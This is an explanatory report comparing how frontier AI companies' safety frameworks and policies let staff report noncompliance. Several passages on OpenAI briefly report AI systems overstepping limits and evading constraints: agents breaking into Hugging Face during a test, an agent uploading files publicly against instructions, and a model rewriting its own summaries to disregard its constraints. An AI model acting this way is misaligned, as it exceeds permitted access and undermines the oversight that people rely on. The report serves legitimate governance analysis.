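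The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its first under the new RSP, has no section on staff reports. The report does have a section for reviewing earlier decisions and progress on safety plans, but there was nothing to review because there was no previous report. Anthropic plans to use that section in future to cover its decisions about models and any missed or revised goals. Neither topic would require it to publish the number of noncompliance reports.

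Anthropic wrote in the report that employees "routinely report surprising or concerning behaviors" by Claude, its family of models, through a feedback button and Slack, especially in the first few days after a new model becomes available inside the company. This suggests that staff are used to pointing out faults, but it is weak evidence about whether they would report a manager who ignored the RSP. Reporting a strange answer from Claude carries almost no personal risk, whereas reporting a manager might affect the employee's career.

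The August disclosure about contractor chats shows that Risk Reports can include awkward facts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic also assessed its own safety as worse than it had in February. If Anthropic publishes such things, it might also be willing to publish basic figures on staff reports. Annual totals, with topics described broadly, would be unlikely to identify anyone unless there were very few reports.

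During a review of the RSP, Anthropic gave METR informal details about use of the reporting system, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their internal reporting policies. It thinks a commitment to report such information regularly would show that Anthropic took the process seriously.

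### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's criticisms

AIWI welcomed the publication of the policy in December 2025. OpenAI was the only major AI company that had already published its policy, and AIWI noted that it did so after scandals in 2024. AIWI credited Anthropic with acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That may be a little generous, since SB 53, which contains whistleblower rules, was due to take effect two weeks later. However, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish the policy.

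AIWI also praised Anthropic's promise to monitor how well it follows the policy, through internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had publicly made such a promise. But AIWI pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what it would measure or how the reviews would work.

Most of AIWI's criticisms were questions about scope. It could not tell how the RSP policy fitted with Anthropic's unpublished policies on other misconduct, and called this "a bit confusing". It also asked exactly which outsiders the policy covered, since research partners and organisations testing Anthropic's models seemed to be included. An outside tester may be the only person who knows that a company ignored a result, so the answer could matter as much as the rules for employees.

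The third question was about the law. Anthropic treats raising an RSP concern internally as a legally protected activity, but AIWI could not identify the legal basis for this. An employee protected by statute may be able to enforce that protection against Anthropic in court, while one protected only by company policy may have to argue that the policy is binding. Employees would want to know which applies before reporting a concern under their own name.

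AIWI supported its case for openness with figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and rewards whistleblowers. The whistleblower had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If the two groups were comparable, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator.

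The groups are not really comparable, because one consists of successful tips and the other of people who suffered for reporting. A large gap is also unsurprising, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures still support the narrower point that reporting internally exposes people to a risk they can avoid by going outside. A company that wants to hear from its staff first therefore has to give them good reason to trust it.

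AIWI therefore asked companies, besides publishing a policy, to track the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation and the satisfaction of the people who reported. It also hoped that Anthropic would publish its results in redacted form. Each figure would need careful interpretation. A high share of anonymous reports, for instance, might mean that staff feared their managers, or that the hotline was easier to find than the right email address. Trends over several years would be more useful than a single figure.

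Two months later, Anthropic moved in the other direction when it dropped the RSP's promise of periodic public information on internal reports.

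## OpenAI's clause and the company policy it relies on

OpenAI leaves much more to its internal policy than Anthropic does. The noncompliance clause in its Preparedness Framework is two sentences long. An employee who wants to know who will read a report, or whether it can be anonymous, has to turn to the Raising Concerns Policy.

The clause dates from April 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI published a new version of the policy that changed how the company handles reported breaches, but OpenAI did not change the clause.

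### The beta of December 2023

The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had no clause on staff reporting of noncompliance. Its nearest provisions concerned access to information. Under it, the team that ran the tests sent a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of staff from across the company that advises on the framework. The board received documents without having to ask for them. OpenAI also promised to make reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions where it kept research projects separate.

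An engineer could have spotted a breach by reading those documents, but would then have had to report it through the company's ordinary channels. From April 2024 these included the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. Any team could also use the monthly report to argue for changes to the framework, such as stronger rules, but this did little for someone who had seen a colleague ignore the existing ones.

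### The clause in version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework on 15 April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report potential violations of the framework or concerns "about its implementation". The framework also commits OpenAI to track and "appropriately investigate" potential noncompliance, and to correct any that it substantiates.

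The clause is broader than Anthropic's because it refers to implementation. For example, OpenAI says it intends its tests to use the best available scaffolds, the tools and prompts that help a model show its full ability. Because this is only a stated intention, a hurried team that used weak scaffolds might not have violated anything, but an employee could still report the weak scaffolds as poor implementation.

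Some of the framework's rules are firm requirements, and breaking them would clearly be a violation. OpenAI must run a set of automated tests on every covered model before release and send the results to the SAG. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. Other provisions leave OpenAI a choice. It will arrange outside testing only if it decides that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available, so the absence of outside testing would rarely be a violation.

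The framework also gives some people the power to settle what counts as a breach. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides, but the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions and can do so without the SAG. An employee who thinks leaders were wrong to overrule the SAG therefore has no violation to report, but could report that leaders had released a model without testing it.

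OpenAI promises to investigate noncompliance that staff report or that the company has "otherwise identified". The clause closely resembles one Anthropic had published six months earlier, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that two of its new internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. Anthropic dropped its equivalent duty in 2026, and OpenAI's wording has been stronger on this point since then.

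The clause gives much less detail about the rest of the process. It doesn't specify who receives reports, although the SAG would be an obvious candidate because it oversees adherence to the framework. The clause also doesn't require anyone to tell the board about a breach. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, but it would have to know what to ask for. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public about breaches either. It commits to publishing information about its test results and safeguards for major releases, but it could do that without disclosing that a team broke a rule.

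Version 2 also reduced what staff and directors see by default. Employees can now request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. The beta had promised to make the reports themselves visible, with redactions. Having to request a summary creates a small problem for anonymous reporters, because someone may remember who asked. The new version also drops the sentence about sending documents to the board without a request.

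OpenAI lists twelve key changes in the log at the back of version 2. The new clause is not among them.

### The policy in 2024 and 2026

The clause links to the October 2024 edition of the Raising Concerns Policy, which is three pages long and does not mention the Preparedness Framework. The January 2026 edition is several times longer and does mention it. The table compares both editions with the clause, using the same seven parts as before.

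| Part | Framework clause (April 2025) | Policy, October 2024 | Policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Potential violations of the framework and concerns about its implementation | Violations of law or company policy, including policies on AI safety | Noncompliance with the framework, as an "AI Safety Concern". Intentional violations of AI safety policies also count as misconduct. |
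| Who can report | Any employee | Officers, employees and extended workers | Anyone who provides services to OpenAI, including interns and contractors |
| Who receives the report | Not stated | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | For AI safety concerns, colleagues in normal discussion, or the Compliance team at any time |
| Anonymity | Not stated | Through the Integrity Line | Through the Integrity Line |
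| Protection from retaliation | Not stated | OpenAI bans retaliation, even if the concern proves unfounded | OpenAI bans and defines retaliation, and also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct |
| Investigation and feedback | OpenAI tracks, investigates and corrects. No promise of feedback. | OpenAI investigates alleged misconduct and may give feedback to named reporters | Compliance reviews AI safety concerns and says when the review has ended. Misconduct gets an investigation with target dates. |
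| Escalation and disclosure | None | Some categories go to the board's Audit Committee | AI safety concerns may go to senior leaders, the SAG or the Safety and Security Committee. No promise of public notice. |

Under the 2024 edition, an employee had to infer that breaking the Preparedness Framework violated company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. The inference was reasonable, but someone in human resources might not have made it. In the new edition, OpenAI (2026) lists noncompliance with the framework first among its examples of AI safety concerns, so a recipient can no longer dismiss such a report as outside the policy.

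The new policy also covers more people than the clause. Contractors can use it, though OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first if a concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. Former employees get explicit protection only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it. The policy gives no clear internal route to a researcher who leaves OpenAI's San Francisco office and then realises that a test was never run.

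**Anonymity.** Staff can stay anonymous only by using the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to work out who sent a report, and that it can exchange messages with reporters without learning their names. The 2024 edition also barred staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the line (OpenAI, 2024). The main text of the 2026 edition has no such ban. OpenAI instead promises to respect requests for anonymity and to share information only with people who need it. A manager who asked the team who had complained would have broken the 2024 rule, but under the 2026 edition someone would have to argue that the questioning was itself retaliation.

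The 2026 definition of retaliation is a clear improvement because it includes subtle treatment such as isolating someone or repeatedly singling them out. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", where many disputes about retaliation would begin, since a manager can punish a reporter through a poor review. Reporters must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

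OpenAI's policy protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, a protection that Anthropic's RSP lacks. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an engineer who refused to ship a model after a manager knowingly skipped a required test would have a good claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the test had been missed by accident.

**Reports to government.** In 2024 OpenAI said it would not stop staff from reporting to three named US agencies or to any other body that enforces the law. This was of limited use to someone reporting a breach of a voluntary framework, because it was hard to say which agency enforced such a framework. Under the 2026 edition, staff are always free to go to an outside authority without notifying OpenAI. It adds Congress to the list and directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for failures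 to comply with SB 53 and for potentially catastrophic safety issues.

OpenAI classes media leaks as misconduct. In a note accompanying the new edition, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees were still prohibited from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It gave US national security as a reason for the prohibition. The EU appendix recognises public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

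### Review or investigation

The least favourable change for staff is that OpenAI now sorts reports of noncompliance into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles the two very differently.

Someone who reports misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days. OpenAI then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

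When someone raises an AI safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts on the subject to try to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The team may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision handled by the right people, or it may refer the matter to senior leaders, the SAG or the board's safety committee. OpenAI sets no timeline for this process and says that it is "not considered a formal investigation".

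That approach makes sense for most of the concerns on OpenAI's list, which includes biased outputs, gaps in red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and emerging risks from new capabilities. Reasonable colleagues disagree about these issues, and OpenAI notes that resolving them often takes a lot of context. Treating each disagreement as an accusation would make people less willing to speak up.

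Noncompliance with a written rule is a different problem. Suppose the chief executive, fully informed by the safety team, approves a release before the automated tests have finished. A reviewer could close the case because the right person made an informed decision, even though the framework requires every covered model to go through those tests before release.

The clause is therefore hard to reconcile with the policy. In the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate potential noncompliance and to correct it where a report is substantiated. The second promise has no effect until someone decides whether the report is correct, and OpenAI did not design its review of AI safety concerns to decide that. The company could reply that a review by Compliance and technical experts is an appropriate investigation, whatever it is called, and the word "appropriately" allows that reading.

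An intentional breach should go through the misconduct route, which has the fuller process. But a reporter often knows only that a test did not run, and an investigation would find out whether someone skipped it on purpose. Compliance oversees both kinds of report, so it could move a case from one route to the other as facts emerge. OpenAI also invites staff to report even when they are unsure whether something amounts to misconduct. It would help if a reporter with any evidence of intent mentioned it at the start.

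OpenAI's 2024 policy was not clearly better than the current one. OpenAI promised to investigate breaches of the law and of its employee handbook, but it sent concerns about product launches to the teams responsible for those launches. A complaint about an untested launch could have gone to the people who launched the product. This is less likely now because Compliance handles any concern that staff escalate to it.

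In either edition, OpenAI's route to the board is weaker than Anthropic's, which provides quarterly updates on every report. OpenAI tells the Safety and Security Committee about an AI safety concern when Compliance or others think it appropriate. The SAG is an awkward alternative when the complaint is about its own reading of the framework, and the company's leadership appoints its members.

### What follows from relying on another document

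Under the procedure for changing the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI set out no comparable procedure in the Raising Concerns Policy. When it published the new edition on 12 January 2026, OpenAI wrote in a note that it had "recently revised" the policy and described the protections, but did not list what had changed. A reader has to compare the two editions to find the missing ban on identifying reporters or the sentence about formal investigations.

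The link in the April 2025 framework also leads to the older text. An employee who relied on that text would not learn that OpenAI now treats noncompliance as an AI safety concern, or that the California hotline exists.

Relying on a company policy let OpenAI add the hotline soon after SB 53 took effect without revising its technical rules, and staff need to learn only one reporting system. The January edition of the policy also gave staff several things the framework never had. But OpenAI could remove them just as easily, and someone tracking only the Preparedness Framework would not notice. The company could keep relying on the policy and still write the most important protections into the framework itself, as Anthropic did when it moved its promise against retaliation into the RSP.

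### The rewrite of the framework in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to solve a test question. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's unreleased model, Astra, was approaching the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

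It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a new version of its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and its description of that threshold matches the April 2025 text. The noncompliance clause in that text is the latest wording that can be confirmed, and OpenAI's announcements do not make clear whether the rewrite will keep it.

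The clause's reference to implementation could matter for OpenAI's statements about timing. In version 2, OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI only expected the update, so missing it would probably not be a violation, but an employee could raise it as a concern about implementation. The halt is a much firmer commitment, so an employee who saw work on a Critical model continue before OpenAI had specified those safeguards and controls could report a violation.

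OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now required safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. It also said it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A training run that can reach the internet would depart from what OpenAI had told the public, but an engineer who found one could not clearly call it a violation of the Preparedness Framework unless OpenAI had written the rule into the framework. The engineer could still raise it as an AI safety concern, but the framework's promise to investigate and correct breaches might not apply. Similarly, OpenAI said in November that its SAG "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, whereas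 the 2025 framework makes the SAG responsible for assessing safeguards in every release the framework covers. Staff need to know which statement binds the company.

OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations. When OpenAI published that framework in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

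### Reporting a misbehaving model

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate system through which employees can report misbehaviour by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI published six such cases the same day.

Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators look at what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether OpenAI should publish it. They then place each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish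 cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

The employee who flags a case can also ask for it to be made public. Technical staff decide whether to publish it, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports.

These targets are more specific than anything OpenAI offers someone who reports noncompliance as an AI safety concern, and the system is designed to lead to publication. But the system covers the conduct of models. In one of the six cases, OpenAI had told a group of agents to use only local files, but one uploaded files to the public internet and shared the link with the others. An employee could report that without accusing any colleague of breaking a rule.

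A model's misbehaviour can lead to noncompliance by the company, though. In another of the cases, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model has High or Critical capabilities and testers discover a tendency to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's argument that its safeguards are adequate must remain sound despite that tendency. If an employee flagged such behaviour in a High model and the company then released it based on an argument written before the discovery, the employee's complaint would now be about the company's decision, and they would need the Raising Concerns Policy as well as the misalignment process.

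The safety leaders who assess a flagged case may also be responsible for the safeguards that failed. Someone worried about that could report the case to Compliance, which is outside the alignment teams.

### Criticism and ignored warnings

Much of the outside criticism in 2026 was about how long OpenAI took to tell the public about incidents involving its agents. One of the six cases published in September dated from October 2025. OpenAI largely accepted the criticism, calling its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and saying it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report.

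The Raising Concerns Policy is open to a similar complaint. OpenAI promises to track each concern internally, but the policy does not commit it to publishing the kind of figures that AIWI wants companies to keep, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff use the policy to report breaches of the framework.

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had set aside warnings from two employees. The account would be evidence about how well the clause works if the employees had reported a breach of the framework through Compliance. If they had instead raised safety concerns in ordinary discussion, as OpenAI encourages staff to do, it would be better evidence about that informal route, where Compliance may never learn that anyone objected.

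## What Microsoft and xAI promise staff who report a breach

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers staff reporting in a single sentence. Employees "have the ability to report" concerns about the framework through existing channels, with protection from retaliation and an option to stay anonymous. These channels serve the whole company, as OpenAI's do, but Microsoft does not name them, whereas OpenAI links to its policy.

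xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that develops the Grok models, wrote two sentences about staff. In one, it promised an anonymous internal route for reporting noncompliance. In the other, it mentioned whistleblower protections for employees who warn the government. Both appear in xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), released on 10 February of that year, and xAI had removed both by 30 June 2026.

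| Part | Microsoft, 2025 and 2026 | xAI, February to December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Concerns about the framework, its implementation or Microsoft's AI governance in general | Internally, noncompliance. To government, imminent threats to public safety. | Critical incidents and imminent threats. No mention of noncompliance. |
| Who can report | Microsoft employees | xAI employees | Employees. Users and other outsiders can give feedback. |
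| Who receives the report | Existing company channels, which the framework does not name | Not stated for internal reports | Not stated. "Risk owners" monitor for incidents. |
| Anonymity | Optional | Promised for internal reports | Only as a possible feature of monitoring after release |
| Protection from retaliation | Promised | Promised for internal reports. For reports to government, xAI mentions existing protections. | Not mentioned |
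| Investigation and feedback | Not promised | Not promised, though xAI says it regularly reviews its own adherence | xAI investigates incidents. No promise of feedback. |
| Escalation and disclosure | None for staff reports | None for staff reports. xAI "may publish" information about its adherence. | Incident reports to authorities where the law requires them |

### Microsoft's two versions

Microsoft has revised its framework once, in February 2026. The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that all employees "are encouraged to report" their concerns. This is friendlier than saying that they have the ability to report, but it adds no new step to the process.

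Microsoft also now promises protection from retaliation in a separate sentence. The 2025 text tied that protection to using the reporting channels. The new sentence covers "employees who raise concerns", so someone who complained to a manager by email could reasonably claim protection too. It much less clearly covers an employee who went to a journalist, because the rest of the paragraph is about internal reports.

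Microsoft also says it uses Trust Code, its annual company-wide course on business conduct, to encourage people to speak up. This could help staff remember that the reporting channels exist. But Microsoft does not say that the course covers the frontier framework, and a course for all staff probably doesn't spend long on capability tests.

In its change log, Microsoft links the 2026 update to the EU Code and to new laws in California and New York. It lists several specific changes, none about reporting, followed by "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". The rewording of the clause presumably falls under that last item. Microsoft gave no other reason for it.

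Staff can raise a wide range of concerns under either version. An engineer who thinks Microsoft set its risk thresholds too high can use the same channels as one who saw a colleague skip a test. Anthropic offered staff something similar in a footnote but removed it in 2026.

Microsoft says much less about what happens after a report. It doesn't promise in the framework to investigate the report or reply to the reporter. Executive officers or their delegates approve each release and judge whether the recommendation to release rests on a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. If an engineer believes the testers didn't make that attempt, these officers may already have decided that they did. Internal audit and the board oversee the framework, but Microsoft doesn't commit in it to sending them staff reports.

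Microsoft gives more detail about incidents. Employees, customers and outsiders can report problems with a model's performance through separate channels. The 2026 version adds that when Microsoft or others identify a serious incident, Microsoft will investigate, report to regulators as appropriate and review its response afterwards. An employee who reports a dangerous answer from a model therefore knows roughly what could follow, while one who reports a missing test does not.

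The February 2026 update also changed what counts as a breach. Microsoft runs a quick screening of its most advanced models and then a deeper assessment of any that show frontier capabilities. Under the first version, it had to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, so a missed one was easy to spot. Now it repeats the assessment only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, so an employee who thinks a repeat is overdue has to argue that a change was material. Microsoft did list this change in the log, saying it wanted to match emerging industry standards.

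The screening is easier to check than before because Microsoft added a round after post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Microsoft still repeats the screening every six months.

### The channels behind Microsoft's clause

The existing channels almost certainly include the Integrity Portal, Microsoft's internal site for reporting misconduct. According to *New Microsoft Feature Lets Staff Flag Product Misuse* (Sharma, 2025), the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in a memo on 5 November 2025 that the portal had a new section, Trusted Technology Review. Staff choose it when the portal asks for the type of report.

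Microsoft was then facing criticism over claims that its technology had supported surveillance linked to Israel's military. Sharma describes the form as a place for ethical, legal or human rights concerns, which would not obviously include a missed capability test. The memo's wording, as quoted by GeekWire, is broader and covers reports of practices that may violate company policies on "the development and deployment of our technology". An engineer could reasonably treat the frontier framework as one of those policies.

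In the memo, Microsoft promised to "follow up to address this information" and said that staff could report anonymously and that its standard non-retaliation policy applied. The promise to follow up is vague, but it goes further than the framework, which doesn't commit the company to any follow-up.

The portal had no section for technology concerns during the framework's first nine months. Microsoft revised the framework three months after adding the section, but the revised version still did not mention it. If the framework had included one sentence naming Trusted Technology Review, staff would not have had to search for it.

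The framework's clause covers only employees. Microsoft's Standards of Business Conduct, the rules that Trust Code teaches, also apply to executives and the board. Neither the clause nor the published memo makes clear whether a contractor who runs tests for Microsoft could use the portal on the same terms.

### xAI's five versions

xAI has changed its text more often than Microsoft and explained less. The table sets out how the wording on staff and on the company's own duty to alert the authorities changed.

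| Version | Internal reports | Reports to government | xAI's own notice to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 February 2025 | xAI "will allow" anonymous reports of "noncompliance" | Employees "have whistleblower protections" | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat |
| Draft, 20 February 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 20 August 2025 | "Noncompliance" becomes "nonadherence" | Unchanged | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it decides this is warranted |
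| 30 December 2025 | "Will allow" becomes "allow" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 30 June 2026 | Removed | Removed | xAI sends incident reports where the law requires them |

Staff had almost nothing to report under the first draft, because xAI wrote it for future models that it had not begun to develop, and many of the limits on test scores were placeholders such as "X%" with an example beside them. The second draft, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) of 20 February, did not change the two sentences about staff. Its main change was to widen an exception that let Grok answer dangerous questions, adding those whose answers were easy to find online.

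xAI had planned to publish an update within three months. The next version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), carries the date 20 August, six months after the second draft. It covered current models and contained two actual limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Staff could now compare a result with a number. However, xAI also allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by a particular benchmark, so even a failed test might not settle whether xAI had broken its rules.

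xAI's switch from "noncompliance" to "nonadherence" probably makes little difference to staff. A cautious lawyer might prefer "nonadherence" because it sounds less like a breach of law, but xAI did not explain the change.

The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is the only one worded as though staff could already report anonymously. xAI wrote it to comply with SB 53. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* explains that this law makes the commitments in a developer's framework legally binding, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. So for six months, xAI may have had a legal duty to keep the anonymous route open.

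In all four versions, xAI's promise of a reporting route appears in a list of information that it "may publish", alongside benchmark results and staff surveys. xAI did not name a recipient or describe how to send a report. A new employee who read the document carefully would know that a route was supposed to exist but would have to ask someone how to use it, which could make it harder to report anonymously.

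### The version issued after the merger

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, as Park reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026). xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published four months later and still in the name of xAI LLC, omits both sentences about staff. xAI included no change log and gave no reason for the omission.

Two brief mentions of staff reporting remain. xAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it might learn of a critical incident or imminent threat, along with red-teaming and public comments on X. Here the phrase means an employee raising the alarm, not someone passing a report up to the board. xAI also says that its monitoring after release "may include" anonymous reporting channels. That monitoring concerns the model's risks, so the channels are at best an indirect way to report that the company ignored its own rules.

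xAI staff who raise an alarm may have to take it to a risk owner, the person xAI makes responsible for reducing a given risk. Risk owners are well placed to deal with a dangerous model, but they are poor judges of a complaint that they themselves skipped a test.

xAI may still run an anonymous channel under an internal policy, or SpaceX may have one that covers the division. Removing a sentence from a public document doesn't prove that the channel closed. But outsiders now have no public promise to hold xAI to, and neither do employees unless they have seen such a policy.

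The timing is unfortunate because the June text gave staff more to report in some respects. xAI now says that it will assess each frontier model fully at least once a year and proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. An employee could check whether the yearly assessment happened. But xAI has dropped its two numerical limits from 2025, so "acceptable" is harder to dispute. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that the frameworks of five developers, including xAI, had become fuller but had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions.

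xAI makes other safety promises outside the framework. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company says that it publishes detailed model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, for each of its frontier models. Park reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 9 July without one. If so, an employee could point to a broken public promise but perhaps not to noncompliance, because the June framework requires xAI to document its assessments and does not say that it will publish a model card. The page invites anyone who finds a safety issue with a model or product to get in touch, and offers no separate route for staff.

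The old promise would also have suited the merged company poorly, since it covered only "xAI employees". Tesla engineers reportedly moved to work on Grok in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). If they stayed on Tesla's payroll, the promise would not have covered them.

### What counts as an imminent threat

The sentence about government reports covered only imminent threats to public safety, which xAI did not define. If xAI released a new Grok model that answered 1 in 10 restricted biology questions, twice the limit it set in August 2025, the release would seem to breach the framework. But an employee would struggle to call the threat imminent unless someone was known to be planning an attack.

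The wording is narrow because xAI put the sentence in a list of steps it might take in an emergency, directly after the one about contacting law enforcement. xAI was describing how it would respond to a coming disaster and mentioned employees in passing.

xAI's commitment to notify agencies grew weaker in August 2025, when "would immediately notify" became "may notify". Under the February draft, an employee who saw managers fail to report an imminent threat could have said that they were departing from it. From August, the managers could answer that they had not found notice warranted. The change made the employee's own freedom to contact an agency more important. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' frameworks at between 8% and 34%, found that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them, as "may" does here.

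### Setting up a procedure or acknowledging a right

A clause that sets up a reporting procedure gives staff something they would not otherwise have. Anthropic's RSP, for instance, lets them choose who receives a report and requires the company to investigate and update the board. If Anthropic ignored a report, it would violate that clause, and staff could report that too.

xAI's sentence about government reports only acknowledged a right that comes from the law. Legislatures decide whether an employer may punish someone for contacting an agency, so xAI did not change its employees' legal rights when it deleted the sentence. An employee fired for such a report would have to rely on a statute, and xAI did not name one.

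Such a sentence can still be useful, because people often don't know their rights. But an employee who read only about "imminent threats" might wrongly assume that the law doesn't protect reports of anything less urgent, and so not report something that a statute covers.

xAI's internal sentence went further, since a promise of anonymity and protection from retaliation is one that the company itself can keep or break. But it stopped short of a procedure. An employer that allows reports has agreed not to block them, and has not agreed to read them or do anything about them. Deleting this sentence in June 2026 did cost staff something, though how much depends on whether a working channel ever stood behind it.

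Microsoft's clause creates no new channel, since an employee could use the Integrity Portal even if the framework had never mentioned reporting. It does state that concerns about the framework belong in the existing channels. It is probably more useful in practice than xAI's clause was, even though xAI's referred directly to noncompliance, because Microsoft staff can find a portal and choose a category.

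### Two tests of xAI's promise

The press has reported two allegations that bear on the August 2025 version of xAI's policy, the second in June 2026. In the first, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported in The Information that xAI had already departed from the policy. The story appeared about six weeks after the date on the policy, in the week California's governor signed SB 53. It is unknown whether any employee had tried to report the breach internally.

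The other case is a lawsuit in California state court by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety.

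Even if Kim's allegations are true, xAI's clause might not have helped him much. xAI promised protection to people who anonymously reported nonadherence, but Kim says he complained openly to his supervisors. His complaint was also reportedly about priorities, and a company can neglect safety without breaking a specific rule. Microsoft's wording would fit a complaint like his more easily because it covers AI governance in general and any employee who raises a concern.

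xAI published the framework without its promise against retaliation 19 days after Bloomberg reported the lawsuit. Nothing public connects the two events, and a rewrite of that size had probably begun earlier.

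## What Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks say about staff reports

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and none has a noncompliance reporting clause. Meta's first framework had none either. Meta added one in its second version, but the clause describes a procedure that the company was still developing.

Staff can still raise concerns through other channels. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are both listed on a US stock exchange, and US law requires listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. Both companies' codes of conduct also provide channels for a wider range of concerns. It is uncertain whether these channels cover breaches of a safety framework.

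### Google DeepMind's four versions

The words "concern", "violation", "noncompliance", "retaliation" and "whistleblower" do not appear in the main text of any version. The word "report" refers only to a RAND study on the security of model weights or, in version 3.1, to incident reporting. Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does mention employees, but as users of unreleased models and as a security risk. Google lists background checks and insider risk teams among possible measures against theft of model weights.

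| Version | Who decides on release | Who checks that the company follows the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | The AGI Safety Council, periodically |
| 3.0, September 2025 | The "appropriate governance function" | The company itself, at least once a year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The "appropriate governance function" | Unnamed corporate governance bodies review the yearly assessment |

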